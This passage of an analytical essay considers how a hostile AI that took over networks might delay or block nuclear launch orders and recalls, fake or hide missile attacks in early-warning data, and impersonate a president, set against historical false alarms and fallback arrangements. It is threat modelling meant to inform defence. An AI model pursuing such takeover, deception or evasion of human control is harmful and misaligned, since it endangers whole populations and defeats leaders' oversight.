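An AI that failed to block a launch order completely might still seriously disrupt it, for example by delaying it. The order reportedly includes a launch time, which might already have passed if the order arrived two hours late. Public accounts do not explain what a crew would do then.

The order might also reach only some of the forces. Suppose ten units each have an independent 67 percent chance of receiving it. At least one unit is almost certain to receive it, but the chance that all ten do is about 2 percent. A partly successful AI would therefore find it much harder to prevent every launch than to disrupt a plan that needed many units to act together.

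Two features of American forces make it less harmful if a launch order reaches only some of them. It takes only two of a squadron's five control centres to launch its missiles, so the order does not have to reach all five. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, so in principle it could have enough for the dozens of high-altitude explosions that Vermeer considers. However, it might not be within range of every region where the AI had hardware.

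Cancelling an order is harder, because the cancellation has to reach every unit that received the original. If ten bombers had their orders and each had a 67 percent chance of hearing the recall, at least one would very likely miss it. An AI that had failed to block a launch order might still be able to block its cancellation.

Leaders also need to hear back from crews. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the control centres' radio upgrade lets crews receive orders at extremely high, very low or low frequencies, but send reports only by satellite, at extremely high frequency. If an AI disabled the satellites, a crew could receive an order by low-frequency radio but could not use that system to reply, and telephones might not work either. Submarines usually avoid transmitting because a signal can reveal their position.

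A president who ordered a launch and got no reply would not know whether the order or the reply had been lost. Repeating the same message would probably be safe. Giving the same targets to other forces would be riskier, because both forces might strike them. The president might also wrongly assume that the first order had gotten through and wait for a result that never came. An AI could cause much of the same confusion by blocking only the replies and letting the order through.

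### How independent the links are

The variety of the links would probably defeat an AI that held only civilian infrastructure. A buried cable, a satellite signal and a very-low-frequency transmission fail for different physical reasons, and no single jammer could stop them all. Some of this variety is accidental. The Nautilus Institute notes that in the 1950s the Air Force and the Navy developed incompatible systems, each able to communicate only with its own service's forces. This was inefficient, but it made a flaw in one service's equipment less likely to exist in the other's.

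During a missile attack, leaders might have only minutes to send an order, and an AI could succeed by blocking them briefly. If they were ordering a strike on the AI's own hardware, they would usually have no such deadline. They could try again the next day, from another aircraft or on another frequency, while the AI would have to keep every path closed. Long-term jamming would be especially difficult, since a jammer that transmits for days gives ordinary military forces time to find and destroy it. Officers might also carry an order to a missile base themselves, although public accounts do not show whether crews could accept a hand-delivered order.

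However, the paths partly overlap. The missile-field cables cover only the last stage of an order's path from the president, so they cannot replace radio. The aircraft count as a separate path, but the jam-resistant link that Hays describes between them and other forces uses AEHF satellites, which the missile control centres also use. An AI that disabled AEHF would weaken both. Shortwave and very-low-frequency radio are more separate, but they still depend on the same few command posts to compose and send the order.

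The links may share software too. Cortino and Murphy write that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications to internet-like networks and digital services that it may not have tested under all wartime conditions. The Air Force also plans to give the airborne launch system software-defined radios, which use programs to do what fixed circuits once did. Felt expected these radios to improve encryption and security, and they may well do so, but links that used the same radio software would share its flaws.

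Dependence on accurate time may be another shared weakness. Frequency hopping works only if the transmitter and receiver change channels at the same moment, so their clocks have to agree. Many communication networks set their clocks by GPS. Military equipment can keep its own time for a while if GPS fails, but there is no public information on how long nuclear terminals could do so. A false time signal could be worse than a missing one, because equipment might accept it. In the 2010 incident, one control centre silenced the squadron by transmitting at the wrong moment.

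Some companies also supply more than one system. In Cortino and Murphy's list of modernisation projects, Lockheed Martin is building new warning satellites and upgrading the airborne launch system, while Northrop Grumman is building other warning satellites and the E-130J. An AI hidden inside one of these companies might be able to reach both of its products, even if they share no code.

These overlaps matter most if the AI has already got into military equipment or its supply chain. An AI that had only recently seized civilian networks could probably delay orders and prevent many replies, but it would struggle to stop every submarine and missile crew from eventually receiving a message. If an AI had found or planted a flaw common to the terminals, the worked example's 50 percent chance of a shared failure might be too low.

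Some proposed improvements would make the system faster but its parts less independent. Adkins describes a 2005 Air Force study of replacements for the missile-field cables. With fibre-optic cable, the Air Force could retarget a whole wing of missiles in a fraction of a second, and each squadron could manage with one control centre instead of five. Planners also considered connecting the missile fields to the military's global information network. These changes would make the system work far better on an ordinary day, but losing one control centre would leave a squadron with none, and an AI that got into the wider network would be much closer to the missiles.

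## Whether leaders could trust early warning

Even if an AI could not stop leaders' orders from reaching the forces, it might influence those orders by tampering with the system that warns leaders of incoming missiles. Officials have believed false warnings before, if only for a few minutes, even when no one was trying to deceive them.

### From a missile's heat to a phone call

Much of what the public knows about American missile warning comes from a Senate investigation of several false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) followed the data from the sensors to the command posts. The satellites compare any heat they detect with the heat of known missiles. They have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also respond to other heat sources on the ground and in the atmosphere. Radars then look for the missile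 itself. The two senators considered this double check, called dual phenomenology, a critical part of the design.

People then decide what the data means. The main centre is NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado. In 1980, duty officers at NORAD and three other command posts conferred whenever a sensor picked up something that might be a launch. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a second conference, and steps to protect the forces began. Only a third kind of conference included the president. In 1979 the duty officers conferred 1,544 times on routine matters and 78 times about possible threats to North America. The second kind of conference took place four times in 18 months, and the third had never happened. Hays describes a similar series of conferences today.

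The president would therefore hear of an invented attack only after several groups of officers had failed to dismiss it. They would have little time to do so, because a missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, Cold War satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the Arctic radars about 15. On those figures, a president who waited for the radars to confirm the satellite warning would lose nearly half of the available time.

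A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time. In October 1979 a radar picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom later told Brzezinski the call made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

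### Inventing an attack, hiding one, or blinding the sensors

To fake an attack, an AI would have to make false missiles appear on the operators' screens. It could do this without tampering with a satellite, by altering the data at a ground station, in the computers that combine it, or on the lines to the command posts. Altering the data late in this chain would require breaking into less equipment, but it would leave the original data intact at earlier points, where someone might compare the two and notice the difference.

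To hide an attack, the AI would have to remove the missiles from the data of every sensor that could see them. It could instead cause so many false alarms that operators stopped believing them. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern when they asked whether the controllers in 1980, who had been good at recognising bad data, could have dealt with a real attack that came just after it.

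Hiding an attack would work only until the first warhead exploded. By then, leaders might have lost the chance to leave Washington or to launch missiles that were about to be destroyed. Hiding an attack that long would be valuable to a state planning a first strike, but less so to an AI, which in this scenario has no missiles of its own and could only hide someone else's.

Blinding the sensors would take less skill than the other two attacks, because the AI would only have to stop the data rather than counterfeit it. It could jam a satellite's signals or cut the lines that carry a radar's data. Operators would know at once that something was wrong, but not whether missiles were coming. Hays notes that the Pentagon closed south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, so if the AI blinded the satellites, the remaining radars would be less likely to catch a missile from that direction.

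### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland detected what seemed to be a massive Soviet attack. The system put the certainty at 99.9 percent, according to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. The radar was actually picking up its own pulses, which had bounced off the rising Moon and returned after 2.6 seconds. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that an engineer named Holmes worked this out at home after hearing the signals described over the telephone. The warning had already looked wrong because the computers showed no launch point for the objects and predicted no points of impact, as Time reported in a review of a television reconstruction. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also in New York that day.

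The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that was actually a simulation for testing the computers. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive describes test software that somehow got into the live display. NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but officials had refused for lack of money.

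Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the warning was false. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data straight from the sensors, and within a minute officers there had noticed that this data did not match the display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none, and the satellites, which were working normally, had detected no launches. Officers declared the alarm false in less than six minutes.

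By then ten fighters had taken off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him on board. Nobody told Carter during the alarm. He wrote on Brown's memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*.

A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the next series of alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the chip began replacing some zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

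Hart and Goldwater list three signs of the error: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending. All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was false, but an airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

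Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The system showed false missiles again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), and some bomber crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. According to Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980.

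The best-known Soviet false alarm happened on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system indicated one American missile and then four more. He reported a malfunction before any other sensor could show that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system, but he later said that he had not been sure. Ground radars then detected nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missiles.

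### A more convincing picture

All four alarms were accidents, and several of the clues that exposed them would probably be missing from a deliberate fake. An AI would give every missile a launch point and a target, show hundreds of missiles instead of five, and send the same numbers to every command post. Agahi suggests that AI tools could help operators by comparing the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, but an intruder with the same records could copy those heat patterns.

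The 1979 alarm is the best guide to how leaders would handle a false warning created by an AI, because the simulation that caused it was designed to resemble an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that officers were sceptical from the start, partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. But they ruled out an attack because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Operators could not have relied on a false attack looking wrong on their screens, and they could not rely on that against an AI either.

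Officers at the other command posts could check NORAD's warnings against data that some sensors sent them without going through NORAD's computers. In 1980 the satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles reported to all four command posts, but the other radars reported only to NORAD. An intruder in NORAD's computers could therefore have altered the Arctic radars' data, and officers elsewhere would have had no direct copy to compare it with.

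The repairs after 1980, prompted by a faulty chip, added more ways to check warning data. NORAD installed a screen showing its outgoing messages and stopped using the format of an attack report for its line checks. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the data it received directly before alerting the bombers. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon describes a secure telephone line kept open between the centres so that people could overrule a false computer warning. These changes would also make an intruder's work harder. The telephone line would help most if it ran through different equipment from the data.

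GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring after the repairs, and that NORAD's computers and those of the other command posts did not process data identically. This difference could make an attack harder, since an intruder would have to fool two kinds of software. But if the screens often differed for harmless reasons, officers might overlook a difference that an intruder had caused.

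Officers comparing sensors also need to know that the sensors work. In 1979 the satellites detected no missiles, which was good evidence that there was no attack because officers could see that the satellites and their links were operating normally. If an AI had disabled the satellites before putting false tracks on the radar screens, the lack of satellite detections would not have been evidence against an attack. Officers would have been suspicious when the satellites failed, but they might have suspected Moscow rather than an AI.

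### Why two sensors help, and when they do not

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much dual phenomenology helps. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a real attack always sets off both the satellites and the radars, but that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm.

Out of ten million such moments, an attack would be under way in 1,000, and the satellites would detect every one. They would also give about 10,000 false alarms in the other 9,999,000 moments. Only 1,000 of the roughly 11,000 alarms would be real, so after a single alarm the chance of an attack would be about 9 percent.

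This figure is low, even though the sensor is wrong only once in 1,000 peaceful moments, because attacks are even rarer than false alarms. The 99.9 percent certainty reported in 1960 would have been misleading for the same reason if it described only how rarely the radar made mistakes.

Now suppose that both sensors sound the alarm and that their errors are independent. Both give a false alarm together in only one in a million peaceful moments, or about ten times in all. The 1,000 real attacks far outnumber these false alarms, so the chance that an attack is under way rises to about 99 percent.

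An intruder who controls both data streams can undo this. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an intruder is faking an attack at any peaceful moment, there will be about 10,000 faked double alarms alongside the 1,000 real ones. The chance that a double alarm is real then falls back to about 9 percent, so the second sensor adds little.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a severe crisis with Russia, leaders might put the chance at 1 in 100. With the same intruder, a double alarm would mean a 91 percent chance of a real attack. An AI could therefore make the same fake more believable by first causing a crisis. But if the leaders knew that an AI was loose in their networks and put the chance of a fake at 1 in 10, the figure would fall to about 9 percent again, even in the crisis.

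Nobody in a command post has such numbers. Officers would have to estimate within minutes the chance that a warning was fake, probably without knowing which systems the AI had entered.

### Who needs warning

Leaders would not need missile warning to launch a nuclear strike on an AI's data centres or power supplies, because the targets would be buildings on the ground. Losing every warning satellite would not by itself prevent such a strike.

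Leaders would instead need warning to avoid being tricked into a war with another country. Such a war could help a hostile AI, because governments fighting each other would not be cooperating against it and might use up or destroy the weapons and command posts that could threaten it. An AI that still needed people, and so wanted to avoid nuclear war, might still want a false alarm that stopped short of one, to keep two governments suspicious of each other.

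A false warning in one country can also prompt military preparations that alarm another. If American bomber crews start their engines because of missiles that do not exist, Russian intelligence may see the bombers preparing to fly. After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether this could start a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not assure them that it wouldn't, and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". An AI would therefore need to deceive only the country whose warning system was easiest to enter. A human strike on the AI could cause similar alarm abroad.

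### Would blind leaders wait or act?

One view is that leaders who knew their sensors were compromised would hold back. American practice partly supports this. In June 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on the basis of ambiguous computer data. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater agreed that the false alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. Leaders willing to wait half an hour can also find out whether an attack is real, because by then real missiles would have landed.

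That wait would be less risky for the United States than for most countries, because its submarines at sea would survive an attack. The public does not know whether a president would wait. Hays explains that the government deliberately leaves unclear whether it would respond on warning, after the first explosions or after the whole attack.

The opposing view is that leaders who couldn't see what was happening in a crisis would be pushed to act. A country planning a surprise attack would probably begin by disabling its enemy's satellites and communications, so an AI that seized or disabled them would produce the same signs. GAO's account of the earlier alarms was less reassuring than the senators'. It testified in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The National Security Archive cites Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, who argued that officials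 might have launched bombers, or done worse, if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. It also cites Bruce Blair, who thought that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners made launching while under attack part of their war plans.

People may also trust a screen more than they should. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls this automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's own judgement to a machine in a crisis. It would help explain why Strategic Air Command sent crews to their bombers on 6 June, three days after the same system had produced the same kind of false attack. Hart and Goldwater defend the first alert as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting their engines does not start a war. That is fair, but the second alert shows that people can follow a procedure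 even when they have strong reasons to doubt the data.

American leaders who knew that an AI had seized civilian networks would probably show restraint. They could attribute strange data to the AI, and their forces could survive if they wrongly dismissed a real attack. The danger is greater before anyone has identified the AI, when leaders might still blame another country for a blank screen. An AI that wanted to start a war by deception would therefore have its best chance while hidden, and would lose much of that chance by taking over openly.

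Confidence is less justified for countries with small nuclear forces that a first strike might destroy, because their leaders could not safely wait for an explosion to confirm that an attack was real. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation, and the same fear could make those states quicker to act on a doubtful warning. Their leaders could call the supposed attacker and ask, but the call might have to travel over cables and satellites that the AI controlled.

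## Whether older analog equipment would help

Much American nuclear command equipment is older than the public internet, and some of the people who run it think its age protects it. In 2019 Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi commanded the squadron that maintained a 1970s messaging system. Insinna, in *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, quotes him as saying of it, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is the number that lets machines on the internet find one another. If Rossi is right, a hostile AI could control every modern network and still be unable to get into the oldest parts of nuclear command.

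### Five properties that people run together

Someone who recommends "old analog equipment" may want equipment that is analog, old, disconnected from outside networks, hardened against electromagnetic pulse, or operated by hand. Few systems have all five properties, and each property protects against a different threat.

Analog equipment represents a quantity by something that varies smoothly, such as a voltage or the position of a needle, while digital equipment uses numbers. The E-4B command aircraft has analog flight instruments, according to Live Science's *This 'Doomsday Plane' Can Survive a Nuclear Attack*. A simple dial has no program for an intruder to rewrite, but a false signal will still make it show a wrong reading.

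GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) recounts that the Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 and that the Air Force planned to keep it for ten years. Age alone does not make such equipment secure. An old system may have little software and few connections, but its software can contain flaws that nobody has noticed, like the 27-year-old one that Claude Mythos found.

Equipment doesn't have to be old to be isolated from networks. Vox's article *When it comes to nukes and AI* reports that much of US nuclear command is still low-tech, partly because officials want to keep vital systems air-gapped, but engineers can air-gap a new computer too. The sealed code card in a missile crew's safe is disconnected whether it is old or new.

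Hardening means shielding equipment so that an electromagnetic pulse does not destroy its electronics. Hardened equipment need not be analog. A U.S. Air Force fact sheet describes the E-4B aircraft as protected against electromagnetic pulse, with an electrical system built to support advanced electronics. Shielding does not stop malicious code, which arrives as an ordinary signal, but it would matter if leaders used a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse against the AI and then needed working radios to send a second order.

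Missile crews turn their launch keys by hand, which an AI cannot do from a distance. But the keys still depend on electronics, because the crew's command has to travel through the control centre's equipment and along the cables to the silo.

Rossi's messaging system was old and had no internet connection, but it was digital. The Navy's E-130J aircraft will be new, digital and in radio contact with many other systems, but it will also be hardened.

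### The floppy disks

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) carries emergency action messages from command centres to forces in the field. In 2016 GAO found that it ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s. It stored data on eight-inch floppy disks until June 2019, when the Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage.

Each disk held 80 kilobytes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Nuclear Program Still Uses Eight-Inch Floppy Disks*. That is enough for more than 500 emergency action messages of 150 characters, but a three-megabyte photograph would fill 38 disks. With so little space for code, there is also little room for flaws or for anything an intruder might want to hide.

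Rossi described some technicians who had memorised the machine's circuits and could tell from a fault code which part had failed. They would have a better chance than most operators of noticing that it was behaving strangely, but they could not test it completely. Gosler's example of a chip too complex to test had 200 bits of memory, and one of these floppy disks held 640,000.

SACCS has no IP address, so someone with only an internet connection cannot reach it. This is valuable protection against an AI that holds civilian networks. But SACCS is itself a network, and an intruder who got to its lines or terminals would not need the internet. The view that SACCS is unhackable because it predates the internet, reported by the Washington Times (2019), is therefore too strong.

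Its software is not especially old either. Insinna found that young Air Force programmers constantly update it, mostly the parts that missile crews and other users see. An AI that had tampered with the programmers' tools might be able to get its own code into the old machine along with theirs. Rossi also acknowledged recent enhancements for speed or connectivity. By 2019, the system combined a 1970s design with new storage and software, and an intruder would probably try to get in through the newer parts.

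### Plain radio and paper codes

A simple radio has very little software to attack, but anyone with a transmitter on the right frequency can jam it or impersonate the sender. Since AI can clone voices, a familiar voice would be very weak evidence of who is speaking.

Crews can use paper codes to detect forged orders without a computer. Suppose a crew's card lists 20 possible orders, each with its own random eight-character code (the format is invented). The codes total only 160 characters. An AI that intercepted the order for plan 7 would learn that plan's code, but it could not turn the message into an order for plan 8 without knowing plan 8's code. It also could not copy a paper card over a network.

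The method works because there are only a few possible orders, all listed in advance. An officer could not use it to send a page of new instructions, because the card would need a code for every page anyone might write. Longer messages need a code calculated from the text, and doing that by hand is slow and error-prone.

Paper does not protect against jamming. Frequency hopping requires electronics at both ends, because a person could not turn a dial fast enough. An operator with a plain radio can switch frequencies slowly, use more power or repeat the message. Repetition is practical for a 150-character message but much less so for a constant stream of radar data.

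### Parts and people

Old equipment is also hard to keep running. GAO reports that manufacturers have stopped making some Minuteman parts, and that in 2020 the defence secretary allowed the Air Force to hold fewer flight tests each year to save parts for later tests. The missile is performing well, but officials were less sure about the ground electronics, whose diodes, resistors and capacitors could deteriorate too far.

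Skilled people are scarce too. Fully training a missile maintainer takes about six years, so someone who started in December 2026 would finish around the end of 2032. On SACCS, a repair can take hours at a microscope to replace a copper wire in a circuit board. Airmen diagnose the faults, but the Air Force hires civilians to repair them because airmen would need years to become as good. Some of these civilians have more than a decade of experience.

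Repairing circuit boards by hand could be an advantage in a long AI takeover. Technicians usually replace a broken board in a modern machine with a new one from a supplier. A workshop that repairs boards with soldering irons could continue for some time without deliveries from a supplier whose computers the AI controlled. It would still need a stock of components, and the few people who know how to make the repairs would have to be able to get to work.

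Reverting to manual work also requires skills other than repair. Crews would have to check codes without a screen, radio operators would have to choose frequencies themselves, and planners would have to work from paper maps and target lists. They would have to practise before the crisis, because once an AI had cut their communications, they would be unable to reach most of the people who could teach them.

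### What the Pentagon is replacing

In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, said there was "no more margin" to keep the Minuteman system in service, according to the Arms Control Association. GAO now reports that the system may have to operate through 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

Delays to its successor, Sentinel, are the reason. The Air Force originally expected Sentinel to be ready for first use in 2029 and to cost $77.7 billion. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) reports that costs were heading for about $160 billion when the Pentagon ordered a review, and that the Pentagon's July 2024 estimate for a revised programme was $140.9 billion. In February the Air Force expected to finish restructuring the programme by the end of 2026 and to have the first missiles ready in the early 2030s. The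 Russian news agency Interfax reported on 2 December that the Air Force had approved a first flight test for 2027 (*ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*).

The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure for Sentinel but found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. It now plans to replace all 450 silos with new ones, according to Hadley's *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026). The present system has 45 launch control centres. Interfax, citing the manufacturer Northrop Grumman, lists 24 for Sentinel, along with about 8,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) describes the new underground links as hardened, so they should be physically tough. But an AI that got inside would have fewer control centres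 to disable and much more software to search for flaws. Defense Daily's *Sentinel Software Development “Slower Than Anticipated,” GAO Says* quotes the auditors calling Sentinel "software-intensive". Hays adds that digital systems bring supply-chain problems that the analog ones had in a different form or not at all.

The command aircraft are also changing slowly. The Navy's 16 E-6Bs are modified Boeing 707s, a type that Boeing stopped building in 1991. The Navy has delayed its production decision on the replacement, the E-130J, by about a year, to April 2029 (Trevithick 2026, *Navy’s New ‘Doomsday Plane’ Delayed*). It has accepted the first newly built transport aircraft that it will convert into an E-130J (Coughlan, *US Navy Accepts Next-Generation Aircraft To Modernize Strategic Communications*). Looking Glass-Next, the Air Force's replacement for the E-6B in its missile-launch role, was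 still in its very early stages in July 2026.

The Air Force is also replacing its four E-4Bs with E-4Cs. The first E-4C flew in August 2025, and deliveries are expected to continue through 2036, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*. In 2019, an officer confirmed that the Air Force was looking for a replacement for SACCS but would not discuss it. The Air Force does not appear to have announced a retirement date for SACCS since.

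None of the public plans for these systems includes a non-digital fallback, but a secret one could exist. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (February 2026) describes Sentinel as a full replacement of the missile, its launch systems and its command infrastructure, with an architecture adaptable "for the digital era". Some older physical methods will survive in the new equipment. The E-4B carries a 15,000-foot wire for sending orders to submarines (Cenciotti, *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines*, 2026), and Trevithick expects the E-130J to have an antenna very similar to the E-6B's five-mile one. The radio waves will reach submarines as they do now, but digital equipment will prepare the messages.

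The Air Force will operate Minuteman and Sentinel side by side for some years. This may help against a hostile AI, because a flaw in Sentinel's software would not necessarily affect Minuteman. GAO reports that each crew and maintainer will work on only one of the two systems. Once the last Minuteman crews have retrained or left, the Air Force could not return to the old system in an emergency, even if it had kept the equipment.

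### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

Electricity workers in Ukraine switched to manual operation during a cyberattack. On 23 December 2015, intruders broke into three regional power companies and remotely operated their circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines. About 225,000 customers lost electricity, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

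The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, set some servers' backup power to switch off, and disabled devices that connected substation equipment to the companies' networks. These devices translate between older and modern data links, so they are an example of a weakness where old and new equipment meet. The intruders also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout, as CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* describes.

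The companies restored supply by sending people to the substations to work the equipment by hand. The longest outages lasted six hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*. But CISA's account, first published two months later, described all three companies as still operating under constraints. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* adds that the intruders had studied the networks for about six months beforehand.

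Manual operation succeeded because a breaker is a physical switch, which a worker standing beside it can close without the computer that normally controls it. The intruders were elsewhere and could not stop the crews from reaching the substations. Crews could also restore power in stages, because each substation they reconnected could supply its customers while others were still out of service.

Nobody should be able to launch a missile the way a worker closes a breaker. The silos have no crew, and the keys, codes and votes between control centres exist partly to stop anyone from launching a missile alone. If a technician at a silo could bypass these safeguards by hand, the force would have a fallback against a blocked launch but would lose much of its negative control, meaning its ability to prevent unauthorized launches. Nuclear forces can therefore return to manual methods for carrying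 and checking an order, but using them for the launch itself would be much less safe.

A six-hour delay would be acceptable if leaders wanted to strike an AI's data centres, but far too long if missiles were 30 minutes away. The Ukrainian crews only had to reach a substation in their own region, while a president's order may have to cross a continent or an ocean. An AI could also keep attacking after the first evening, targeting whatever people used instead of their computers, including the phones and fuel deliveries that a manual operation would need.

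CISA advises companies to prepare for a breach by assuming that their control system is actively working against them. Nuclear commanders could practise in the same way. Showing false information on some screens during an exercise, instead of switching every screen off, would test whether crews know when to stop trusting the screens as well as whether they can manage without computers.

### Which functions old equipment could support

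Old equipment is best suited to carrying a launch order. The order is short, crews can check it against a paper card, and a slow radio can repeat it until someone hears it. A cancellation could be just as short, and the card could include a code for it. Leaders would still need a working transmitter and crews who had practised receiving orders this way, but not much computing.

Conferences among leaders are harder to secure. Ordinary radios can carry speech, but an enemy can listen, and a code read out at the start of a call confirms only who was speaking then. An AI that could clone the speaker's voice might break in a minute later. Exchanging short coded messages would be safer but would make it much harder to discuss a decision.

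An early-warning radar crew could use older analog equipment to report "no missiles detected" in a few authenticated words, and such a report might have settled the 1979 false alarm. But the crew would still need computers to interpret the radar's signals, and nobody could process the data from an infrared satellite by hand in the minutes available.

Older analog equipment would help planning least if the target were the AI itself. Staff could use existing paper war plans, but those presumably concern other countries' forces. To plan a strike on the AI, they would need current information about its hardware, which a 1970s messaging system could not supply.

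## Who could act if national leaders were cut off

An old radio and a paper card could carry a launch order, but only if someone authorized to give it could reach the transmitter. If a hostile AI had cut off the president or prime minister, crews would need authority from another source or would have to do nothing.

Nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their leaders in four ways. Under succession, another leader takes over the office and its launch authority. Under pre-delegation, commanders have advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies. Under sealed instructions, a submarine crew carries the leader's decision, written before any war. Under automatic or semi-automatic retaliation, machines make all or part of the decision to strike back. Planners designed these arrangements for a nuclear attack by another state, so most of the triggers are signs of destruction.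 An AI takeover might not produce those signs, or might produce false ones.

### Succession

If a US president dies, the vice president takes over, followed by the speaker of the House, the senior senator who presides over the Senate, and the cabinet in a fixed order. Holland, a retired US admiral, wrote in 1988 that no American nuclear weapon can be used without a positive command from the president or the president's successors. Under that rule, the weapons can't be used if none of them can reach the forces.

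The military has its own line of succession for commanders. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command kept an airborne command post called Looking Glass in flight at all times, with a general aboard. If Soviet missiles had destroyed the headquarters near Omaha, the general would have taken charge of the surviving bombers and missiles. Later crews could also send launch commands to the missiles by radio, as the E-6B's crew can today. But unless a president had delegated authority beforehand, the general would still have needed an order from the president or a successor. In an AI takeover, an officer in that position might have working radios but no authority to use them for a launch.

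Succession also requires people to know what has happened to the president. After the 1981 attempt on Reagan's life, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters, "I am in control here", while Vice President George Bush was flying back from Texas. Three people, including Bush, were ahead of Haig in the line of succession. Colleagues and journalists could correct the mistake quickly because telephones and television networks worked.

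An AI that held those networks could divide authority by announcing the death of a living president. It could also prevent a succession by sending routine messages in an isolated president's style, so that the president seemed available. Losing contact with a president does not transfer power automatically, as a death would. The Constitution lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but they would have to confer first, and the AI might have cut them off from each other too.

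### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces the policy to the mid-1950s, when it covered only the air defence of American territory. Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation in May 1957, and officials spent the next three years drafting and revising detailed instructions. The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

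The instructions applied only if a commander had no time or no means to contact the president. They listed the attacks that qualified, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or "Sino-Soviet" forces making a major assault, nuclear or not, on American forces abroad. The authority ended as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* summarises a 1957 draft that limited commanders to military targets and to the size and number of weapons necessary.

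Eisenhower tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. He said that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

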